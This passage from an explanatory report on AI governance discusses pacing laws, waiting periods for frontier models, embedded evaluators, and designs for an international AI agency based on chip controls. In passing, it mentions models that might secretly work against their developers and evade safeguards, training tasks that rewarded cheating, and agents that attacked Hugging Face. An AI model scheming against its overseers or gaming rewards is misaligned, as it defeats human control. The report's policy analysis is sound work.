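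Anthropic had raised the idea in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark called for a globally coordinated slowdown or temporary pause so that the world could adjust, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Their loose model was agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, they made the proposal conditional on the leading laboratories taking part and on a credible way to show that those laboratories had slowed down. Giansiracusa, the mathematician who doubted Anthropic's productivity figures, did not think the call was genuine.

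In July, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to start slowing down. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support.

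### Five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He outlined a five-part law instead.

According to La Nación, developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. The EU's AI Act is weakest at the training and internal-use stages. Mowshowitz supports independent audits of these assessments but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic has its own safety policy, separate from the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

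Government agencies or authorised private bodies would test models and could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Auditors under the California and Illinois laws cannot block a model.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company and judge whether its safety practices were adequate and its controls worked as described. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

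A speed limit would keep developers from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without any human taking part. One suggestion is to require a waiting period before a new model may work on the next one.

Finally, regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if the developer lacked adequate safeguards for those capabilities. This power would let officials stop a developer from training a dangerous model, whereas tests can detect one only after it exists.

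As with the European Commission's interim orders, a developer could go ahead unless officials found a problem in time, which would be hard for a unit of 36 people. If the developer needed permission, a staff shortage would delay the developer instead.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He says complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which rules out the kind of presumption California dropped from SB 813. He would still hold companies liable only when they failed to take reasonable care, rather than impose the strict liability Weil proposed.

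### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published two principles of its own the same day. One, which resembles Amodei's capability thresholds, says a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Like Pachocki, OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity and ask first whether people could still monitor the model.

OpenAI's other principle, which has no counterpart in Amodei's list, is to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits would apply even to a perfectly aligned system, one that reliably does what its makers intend, because people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

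OpenAI's principle is in one respect more radical than anything Amodei proposes, because it might require a developer to stop even if it could show its model was safe. Under Amodei's law, that developer could continue. But OpenAI does not say how high the limit should be, who should set it, or how to compare a model's intelligence with a person's. Perplexity does not provide that comparison because it measures only text prediction. OpenAI also writes about shared standards among developers and does not ask for a law.

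### How much would a waiting period slow things down?

Amodei's plan would impose a waiting period on developers of frontier models with significantly higher capabilities, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. The developer could not use such a model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend the period considerably.

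Suppose a developer takes *g* days to build each generation of models and must then wait *w* days. If older models contribute nothing during the wait, work on the next generation begins only when the wait ends, and the developer completes 365/(*g* + *w*) generations a year.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
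| 40 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

If a generation takes 90 days, Amodei's wait cuts the number of generations a year from about four to between two and two and a half. If AI makes research so fast that a generation takes 10 days, the wait cuts the number from 36 to between about four and five.

The 40-day row is roughly Anthropic's recent pace. Three of its unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (People were still in charge of that work, and the training runs may have overlapped.)

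A fixed wait slows fast research much more than slow research. A 90-day wait halves the pace if a generation takes 90 days, and divides it by ten if a generation takes 10 days. However fast the research becomes, the developer cannot complete more than about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. This is why Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

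The assumption about older models overstates the wait's effect. If older models could do research at half the new model's speed, they would complete 45 days' worth of a 90-day generation during a 90-day wait. The developer would then produce 2.7 generations a year instead of 2. If the new model needed only 10 days per generation, the older ones would need 20 and finish before the wait ended, so the limit of four generations a year would no longer hold. But the models doing the research would all still be at least 90 days old, so each improvement would take longer to contribute to the next.

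The wait also limits how many steps a developer can take without limiting their size. A developer allowed only four steps a year has a reason to make each one bigger, which gives regulators less chance to learn from small accidents. A developer could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of models, none of them "significantly" better than the last. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

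Evaluators would need the waiting period to study the new model. METR spent 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. An investigation that long would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, plans to spend four months at OpenAI, which is longer than either wait.

### What the companies have done without a law

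OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. It has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety and security work is not far enough along. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. La Nación adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

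The 14-day wait exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The exemption makes sense, but safety work is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. If a model repairs a training task that rewarded cheating, the next model may be both safer and more capable. Someone inside the company would have to decide whether the repair counted as safety work.

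These steps came after a period of very fast progress. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall estimate, which allows for more sources of error, is 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it announced the delay, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, on the Bulgarian site Actualno.

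A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, including the warning signs to test for, before it trained a model that needed the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without having published those detailed tests. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said the new one did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. Anthropic made this change alone, though it may have been reasonable.

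### How far evaluators fall short of employees

A waiting period cannot be enforced unless someone can see what a company's models are working on. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to give embedded evaluators access, and Anthropic has come closer to doing so.

Six METR researchers have had company computers, office space and internal tools at Anthropic since October. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

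OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to freely |
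| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI employees can read the company's Slack messages and talk to colleagues, but none of the assessors can use Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any staff member who approaches it and is not on the approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with staff help outsiders find their blind spots.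 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Mowshowitz notes the more basic problem that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That was the main job Amodei had given embedded evaluators, and a pacing law would need them to do it.

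Anthropic's arrangement has problems too. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, and runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports on an open letter in which a group of evaluators argues that nobody with significant other business with a laboratory should evaluate it.

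METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which is separate from the embedded programme and began before it, shows the value and limits of access. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders could not have learned this without access to the private data. But Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. McCandlish said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it would have given other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

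His concern is reasonable, and a law could meet it by requiring that the full report go to a regulator and a shorter one to the public. The law could also bar the company from choosing its own evaluators and give evaluators the right to speak to any employee. Companies are unlikely to offer all of this voluntarily, since each would expose its secrets without knowing whether its rivals would do the same.

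### Would it have any teeth?

Amodei's outline does not specify how large the penalties should be or who would impose them. Illinois's maximum fine of $3 million would do little to deter a developer from skipping a 90-day wait. A court order forbidding the developer to use or sell the model would be a better deterrent, because it would take away what the developer had gained.

Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with much of the essay but does not expect Anthropic to lobby for it. He wrote on X that the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei has since said that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Anthropic's position on the next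 strong bill will be better evidence of its commitment than the essay.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the prospects for a law, but that President Trump could veto it.

### Incumbents and rivals

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because rules protect them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that only established laboratories can afford the lawyers, so they would end up writing the rules and shutting everyone else out. The blogger Manton (2026) had argued in June, in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, that a pause would be convenient for a company that kept earning billions while its competitors stopped developing.

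Legislators could exempt small companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan would, so a start-up would need neither the lawyers nor the evaluators until it became a large developer. A waiting period also slows the leader more than its followers, because it applies to models that advance the frontier. A company six months behind could use its best model for research immediately and catch up. Manton's worry applies more to a pause in development, which would freeze the leader's position while its sales continued.

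The more serious problem for the leaders is that a rival may not slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei called his company's six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A federal law would bind all of them. An agreement among the companies might also solve the problem, but he acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

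An American limit would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a waiting period halved the American pace, as a 90-day wait does in the first row of the table, and Chinese developers continued at the old American pace, they would catch up in 12 to 24 months, unless China also agreed to slow down or export controls on chips held them back. The lead allows some time for safety work, but the United States could not stay at half pace indefinitely without losing it.

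### Is pacing too little?

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short. He believes Amodei's policies would let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not prevent progress from speeding up dramatically.

He is largely right about the waiting period on its own. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled while researchers were still running the work and using AI mainly as an assistant. Under a 90-day wait, they could have kept using the previous assistant and would probably have lost only part of the gain. The wait would slow development much more if AI took over the research and generations became very short, so it is more useful as a protection against a runaway loop than as a way to slow today's laboratories. Slowing them would take a much longer wait or strict capability thresholds.

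Those thresholds may already be overdue. Ajeya Cotra read a report by METR, where she works, alongside Anthropic's safety policy and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, doubt that thresholds can work at all. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably judge how dangerous a model could become, so approving models one by one would let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

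If they are right about the science, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that had to show a model was dangerous before blocking it would approve nearly everything. If the developer had to show that its model was safe and could not, an honest regulator would refuse approval, and development would pause. But officials would face strong pressure to accept a weak safety case from a trillion-dollar company, especially if they believed a foreign rival was about to overtake the company. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would remove that discretion by pausing advanced development until federal rules exist and permanently banning superintelligence.

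## What would an international AI agency do?

A pacing law binds only the developers within its country's reach, so many proposals add an international AI agency to cover the rest. The term can mean anything from a scientific panel that writes reports to an authority that could forbid a training run. A government that would readily join a panel might refuse even to discuss such an authority.

### Seven jobs for an agency

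*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions and groups them into four possible institutions. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and finds seven institutional models. The table matches both schemes to the jobs an agency might do.

| Job | Institution in Ho and colleagues | Model in Maas and Villalobos | Older body with a similar job |
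|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Standard-setting | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building; coordination of policy | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
| Certification | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Coordination of policy | Financial Action Task Force, on money laundering |
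| Inspection | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Enforcement | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Licensing | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Enforcement | None |
| Incident response | None | Stabilization and emergency response | IAEA, for nuclear accidents |
| Sharing of benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries |

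(Both surveys also include joint research, which would need shared laboratories.)

Scientific assessment is the easiest job for states to accept, because a report does not oblige them to do anything. It is harder to do well for AI than for the climate, because much of the evidence on frontier models belongs to the companies that make them, whereas anyone can measure the temperature of the sea. Maas and Villalobos also cite the objection that almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC. AI has no such groundwork, and scientists disagree more about its risks. A panel formed too early might display that disagreement instead of settling it.

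International standards can work with little enforcement. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a country that departs from an ICAO standard only has to notify ICAO of the difference. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that making these differences visible was enough to get nearly every country to adopt the standards. Airlines also need permission to land abroad, which gives their governments a strong reason to conform. An AI developer that uses its best model only in-house has no comparable foreign access to lose.

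Countries may find it easier to agree on how to measure AI systems than on how to regulate them. Maas and Villalobos cite research finding that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. An agency might therefore get both countries to accept a common test of hacking ability long before they agreed on what to do with a model that passed it.

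Licensing would give an agency the most power, because a developer could not proceed without its approval. PauseAI, a campaign group, has proposed requiring licenses for new training runs above a certain size and for deployment.

The eight functions that Ho and colleagues list do not include incident response, and the events of summer 2026 make that look like a serious gap. Since 1986, a convention has required states to give early notice of nuclear accidents whose radiation could reach another country. A similar rule for AI might have helped Australia, which learned of the Medicare break-in 84 days late. But the nuclear convention places the duty on governments, and the American government could not have warned Australia about something OpenAI had not told it. An AI version would also have to make each state require prompt reports from its developers.

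One proposal in the survey by Maas and Villalobos would let an agency issue alerts about dangerous systems, called "red notices" after Interpol's. Developers could contest an alert before an arbitration board. This appeal is fair to developers, but the alert would have to take effect before the hearing, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were active for less than a week.

Sharing benefits is partly a matter of fairness and partly a way to get countries to join. More than 150 countries have no computing hub for AI, and American and Chinese companies run over 90% of the data centres that other organisations worldwide use for AI work, according to International Telecommunication Union figures cited in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026). A country with no frontier developer gives up little by accepting inspections, but gains little unless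 membership brings access to models or chips. Ho and colleagues warn that a general-purpose model useful to a hospital may also be useful to an attacker.

### One training run, three designs

A British company could rent a data centre in Norway with 100,000 advanced chips, train a model on them for 90 days and sell it in Japan. If each chip is rated at 10^15 operations per second and the run uses 40% of that capacity, training would take about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, three times California's threshold for a frontier model. Britain would have authority over the company, Norway over the building and Japan over the sale. The United States would also have some influence, because American companies design most of the chips.

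#### An inspectorate for companies

The international authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would inspect and audit developers, set security levels, and test whether systems complied with safety standards. It could also limit how widely a developer deployed its systems. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then put it into law. The authority would deal only with threats to humanity's existence and leave other matters, such as what an AI should be allowed to say, to each country.

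In the example, international inspectors would deal directly with the British company. They might discover the training run by tracking the data centre's chips and electricity use, a method OpenAI thought could make the scheme workable. They could demand better security during training and later restrict the model to, say, 500 business customers in Japan. Britain and Norway would have accepted these powers when they signed the treaty and would have few decisions left to make.

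OpenAI did not list a power to stop the training run from starting. It separately suggested that states might agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year, backed by a new organisation. The authority would then have to judge whether the British model took up too much of the year's permitted growth, using the same disputed measures of capability that make a domestic pacing law hard to write.

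This authority would be much stronger than the IAEA, whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. If the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may not act. National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear power plants. OpenAI's design would give international officials the inspectors' job and much of the national regulators' work.

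Pooling inspections internationally makes sense because so few people can test a frontier model, and a single inspectorate would apply the same tests to every developer. The main drawback is that inspections could expose secrets. A nuclear inspector can weigh a cylinder of uranium without learning how its owner enriched it, but an AI inspector may need access to the model itself. A copy of the model's weights would be worth billions to a rival company or an intelligence service. Governments that host leading developers might reasonably refuse to admit staff from an agency whose members include their adversaries.

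#### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, tried to avoid that problem by keeping foreign inspectors away from companies. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries. States would first agree on minimum standards, and each would write them into its own law and apply them through its own regulator. The organisation would examine how well each country did this. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that a country could fail because its rules were too lax or because it did not enforce them.

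Certified countries would penalise uncertified ones through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

British and Norwegian regulators would therefore supervise the training run. The international organisation would not normally visit the data centre, although a country short of experts could ask it to monitor companies on its behalf. If Norway's regulator approved every application without reading it, Norway could lose its certificate. Japan would then have to refuse the model and products made with its help, and other members might stop selling Norway chips. The British company would probably move its next run to a certified country. Norway's government could foresee all this, which gives it a reason to regulate properly from the start.

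Sanctions often fail because they are costly to impose, and each country hopes others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. If Japan kept buying the Norwegian model, it would risk losing its own certificate. Members would then have to coordinate to go easy on Norway, rather than to punish it as with ordinary sanctions.

The import ban would be easiest to apply to an AI model sold as a service. It would be much harder to apply to a Norwegian engine part designed with an uncertified model, because the part would look like any other. Customs officers would have to rely on paperwork or investigate the designer.

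The penalty also depends on how much the developer sells. A company with $20 billion in sales, 60% of them in certified countries, would risk losing $12 billion, which is probably far more than good safety practice costs. A laboratory that sells nothing and uses its models only to build better ones would have no sales to lose, so the treaty would have the same gap as the EU's AI Act. A ban on chip exports would help close that gap, but Trager and colleagues treat such a ban as optional.

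Their scheme covers only civilian AI and excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence work. They expect civilian rules to be easier to negotiate and hope they will serve as a trial for military ones. That was sensible in 2023, when private companies did most frontier development. Above the higher capability threshold, though, a government might take over its leading developer, which could remove the most dangerous project in the world from the scheme.

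Reviews of whole countries would also have trouble keeping up with fast research. If developers completed a new generation every 40 days, roughly Anthropic's recent pace, a country certified once a year could produce nine generations between reviews.

#### An inspectorate with control of the chips

Belfield proposes pairing an International AI Agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, much as the IAEA works alongside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under Belfield's agreement, the benefit would be advanced chips, which a country could import only if the agency had certified the country's regulation of frontier AI.

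He would build both institutions gradually. The agency would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, which would begin by testing frontier models. Countries would agree on safeguards at summits, and the agency would monitor compliance and later try out audits and inspections of data centres. For chips, the first step would be to give each advanced chip a unique identity number and an entry in a registry. States would then track every change of ownership and audit chips at random, and manufacturers would eventually add security features to the hardware.

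In this design, Norway cannot import the 100,000 chips unless the agency has certified its rules, so the first important decision comes before the British company has written any code. The registry then shows that a cluster of that size exists, whether or not anyone announces a training run. National regulators read the company's safety case and decide whether the run may start. Belfield wants domestic regulation to cover both training inside a country and training by companies based there. Britain and Norway would therefore both have a claim to regulate the run, and the treaty would have to specify whose approval counts.

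If Norway abandoned its rules after the chips arrived, it would lose future deliveries but keep the chips it had. Researchers estimated in 2024 that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, Norway's chips could after two years train a model that would take nine times as much compute today. Refusing chips is therefore a strong measure against a country that has not yet built its data centres, but it takes effect slowly once they are built.

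Controlling chips suits the higher capability threshold better than controlling trade, because AI agents doing research inside a company need chips even if the company never sells anything. It also handles smaller training runs better than a compute threshold does. Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, but a registry counts all of a developer's chips, including those used for experiments and reinforcement learning, regardless of the size of any single run.

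The three designs give the main decisions to different people:

| Decision | OpenAI's inspectorate | Certification by Trager and colleagues | Belfield's agency and chip agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Norway buy the chips? | Not covered | Exporting countries decide, if they have adopted controls | Exporting countries must refuse unless the agency has certified Norway |
| May the run start? | Unclear | National regulator decides | National regulator decides |
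| Who examines the company? | International inspectors | National regulator, with outside help if the country asks | National regulator, monitored by the agency |
| How widely may the company release the model? | International authority decides | National regulator decides | National regulator decides |
| What happens if Norway stops enforcing its rules? | Not specified | Members refuse its AI products and may stop selling it chips | It can import no more advanced chips |

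### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Two of the three designs borrow directly from nuclear governance, which is not unusual. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy argue that AI is a general-purpose technology built mainly by private companies, that it is hard to detect, and that people still disagree about how dangerous it is.

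The comparison is strongest for chips. Like enriched uranium and plutonium, advanced chips are physical, scarce and very hard to make. Belfield points out that the chip supply is more concentrated. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Large data centres are also hard to hide. He calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which he thought possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses.

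The comparison is much weaker for the software that the chips produce:

| Property | Uranium and plutonium for bombs | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to make? | Yes | Yes | Yes, the first time |
| Can a thief copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| How much does a dangerous use take? | A nearly fixed amount | Less each year | One copy, and the chips to run it |
| Can outsiders detect it? | Often, from physical traces | Large clusters, from their buildings and power use | No |
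| Does it have ordinary uses? | A few | Very many | Very many |

For an agency, the most awkward difference between chips and nuclear material may be the amount needed for a dangerous use. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but no equivalent figure for chips could last. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 1,200 of the same chips in four years, for a run of the same length. An agency that started by monitoring a few dozen very large sites would eventually have to monitor thousands of ordinary ones.

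Controlling chips would still be useful in the early years, because the first developers to reach a dangerous capability will probably need enormous clusters, and delaying others by a few years would give governments time to prepare defences. But a chip agreement can only delay the spread of a given capability, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty can aim to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons altogether.

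An international agency would need security standards for model weights as well as a registry of chips. As Trager and colleagues point out, using a model takes far less computing than building one, so anyone who obtains the weights of the most advanced system can run it without a frontier data centre. An agency could know the location of every large cluster in the world and still miss a model copied onto a few rented servers. The security standards would have to work every time, because nobody can recover leaked weights.

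#### What the nuclear past can teach

Hatz argues that many of the differences between AI and nuclear technology do not matter, because researchers mostly don't use nuclear history as a source of institutions to copy. They use it for concepts for thinking about rivalry, examples of failure, and evidence that serious people once considered very ambitious plans. This is a fair defence of the research, but it gives less support to any particular design. The comparison can be useful in these ways even where it fails, so its usefulness cannot show that an inspectorate for AI would succeed.

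In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled the raw materials for atomic energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. One study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent, and warns that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that does the same. An agency led by the country with the best AI models would raise the same suspicion.

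The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades later. The same study argues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. If that is right, the best time to negotiate over AI might be when the leading countries are nearly equal. A country that expected recursive self-improvement to give it a decisive lead would have less reason to sign.

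Sharing safety technology may also be harder than it sounds. Hatz reports on research into American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. Simple safeguards were easier to share, but complex ones required engineers to work closely together, so each side risked revealing sensitive information. A method for keeping a frontier model under control would probably be complex, and sharing it might reveal how the model was built.

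### What exists in 2026

The United Nations has created two new bodies for AI, but neither can regulate anyone. In February, UN Secretary-General Guterres (2026) announced the appointment of the 40 experts on one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel was due to present a preliminary report in Geneva in July.

The panel's findings feed into the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day annual meeting. It first met in July, chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. In the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, one of the chairs described it as the start of a broad process. Camelli and de Mooij call it a "non-negotiating format", so governments discuss evidence and practice there but do not draft treaties. The UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. Camelli and de Mooij want the meeting to produce a common framework for testing frontier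 models at or before its second session in May 2027, which would be quick by UN standards.

National testing institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is developing shared methods. The network is close to an early stage of Belfield's plan, but it does not certify countries or control chips.

#### The proposals

Many people want something stronger, though they disagree about who should lead it. In Delhi in 2026, Altman renewed his call for an international body. In May, OpenAI supported a body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would reportedly work on safety benchmarks, share information about risks, and coordinate policy on dangerous deployments. The reported tasks do not include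 inspecting developers or restricting their models, powers that OpenAI proposed in 2023.

In the *Financial Times* in July, Altman suggested a US-led forum of governments and independent technical experts. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, objected that he did not mention the United Nations. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, were involved in the UN's AI advisory body. They want an agency that represents the whole world but could start with a coalition of willing countries. They write that the agency would eventually need the United States and China, but that neither should be able to delay the other countries at the start.

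Without the United States and China, a coalition could collect evidence, agree on tests and train regulators, but it could not send inspectors into a laboratory in California or Shenzhen. It might still have some leverage over hardware, since Japan, one of the possible founders Chesterman and Hall list, already restricts exports of chip-making equipment to China. But the agency they propose would not license every model, and they do not mention controlling chips.

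The UN's advisers disagreed about whether a new agency was needed. Carme Artigas, who co-chaired the advisory body, did not want one (Burleigh, 2024, *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international agency for AI*).

After the Seoul AI summit in 2024, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, called for binding, globally agreed regulation. She did so in a statement by The Elders, a group of former leaders that she chaired. The Elders have proposed a treaty to create an International AI Safety Agency, based on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), published in September 2026, argues that the world should govern AI as it has governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases. Robinson wrote it with Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that inspects chemical weapons sites.

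Mark Robinson proposes a two-stage route to an international AI agency, according to a blog post by RCN America DC (2025). The United States and China would first reach an agreement on AI in nuclear weapons systems, possibly by 2028, and the agency would come later.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In a July 2026 Völkerrechtsblog post on what form it should take, the scholar Huang suggested a treaty body with binding safety standards for civilian AI, a fund for technology transfer and a shared pool of computing. States would first sign a general convention, then add detailed protocols as they agreed on more. China has not committed to these suggestions.

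*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, supports a framework centred on the United Nations. It criticises export controls on technology as a zero-sum policy that has failed to stop AI from spreading. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and many universities. The report is dated November 2025 but reached a wider audience a year later.

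That criticism applies to a central part of the two most detailed designs, since Belfield's agreement would build on existing chip controls and certification would be much weaker without them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the report and co-wrote the certification proposal, which suggests that the two positions are at least partly compatible. China might object less to controls if it helped run them and could buy chips by meeting the same standards as everyone else. But the United States would then have to sell advanced chips to a certified China, which its current controls are meant to prevent.

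| Body or proposal | Powers | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Assess evidence and publish reports | Yes |
| UN Global Dialogue | Hold discussions; it cannot negotiate treaties | Yes |
| Network of national testing institutes | Develop shared testing methods | Yes |
| OpenAI's US-led body including China | Set benchmarks, share information and coordinate policy | No |
| Agency proposed by Chesterman and Hall | Gather evidence, support common standards and help national regulators | No |
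| The Elders' International AI Safety Agency | Apply safety rules, on the pattern of the IAEA | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not settled in July 2026 | Proposed by China in 2025 |
| World Internet Conference framework | Coordinate governance through the UN | No, it is a set of recommendations |

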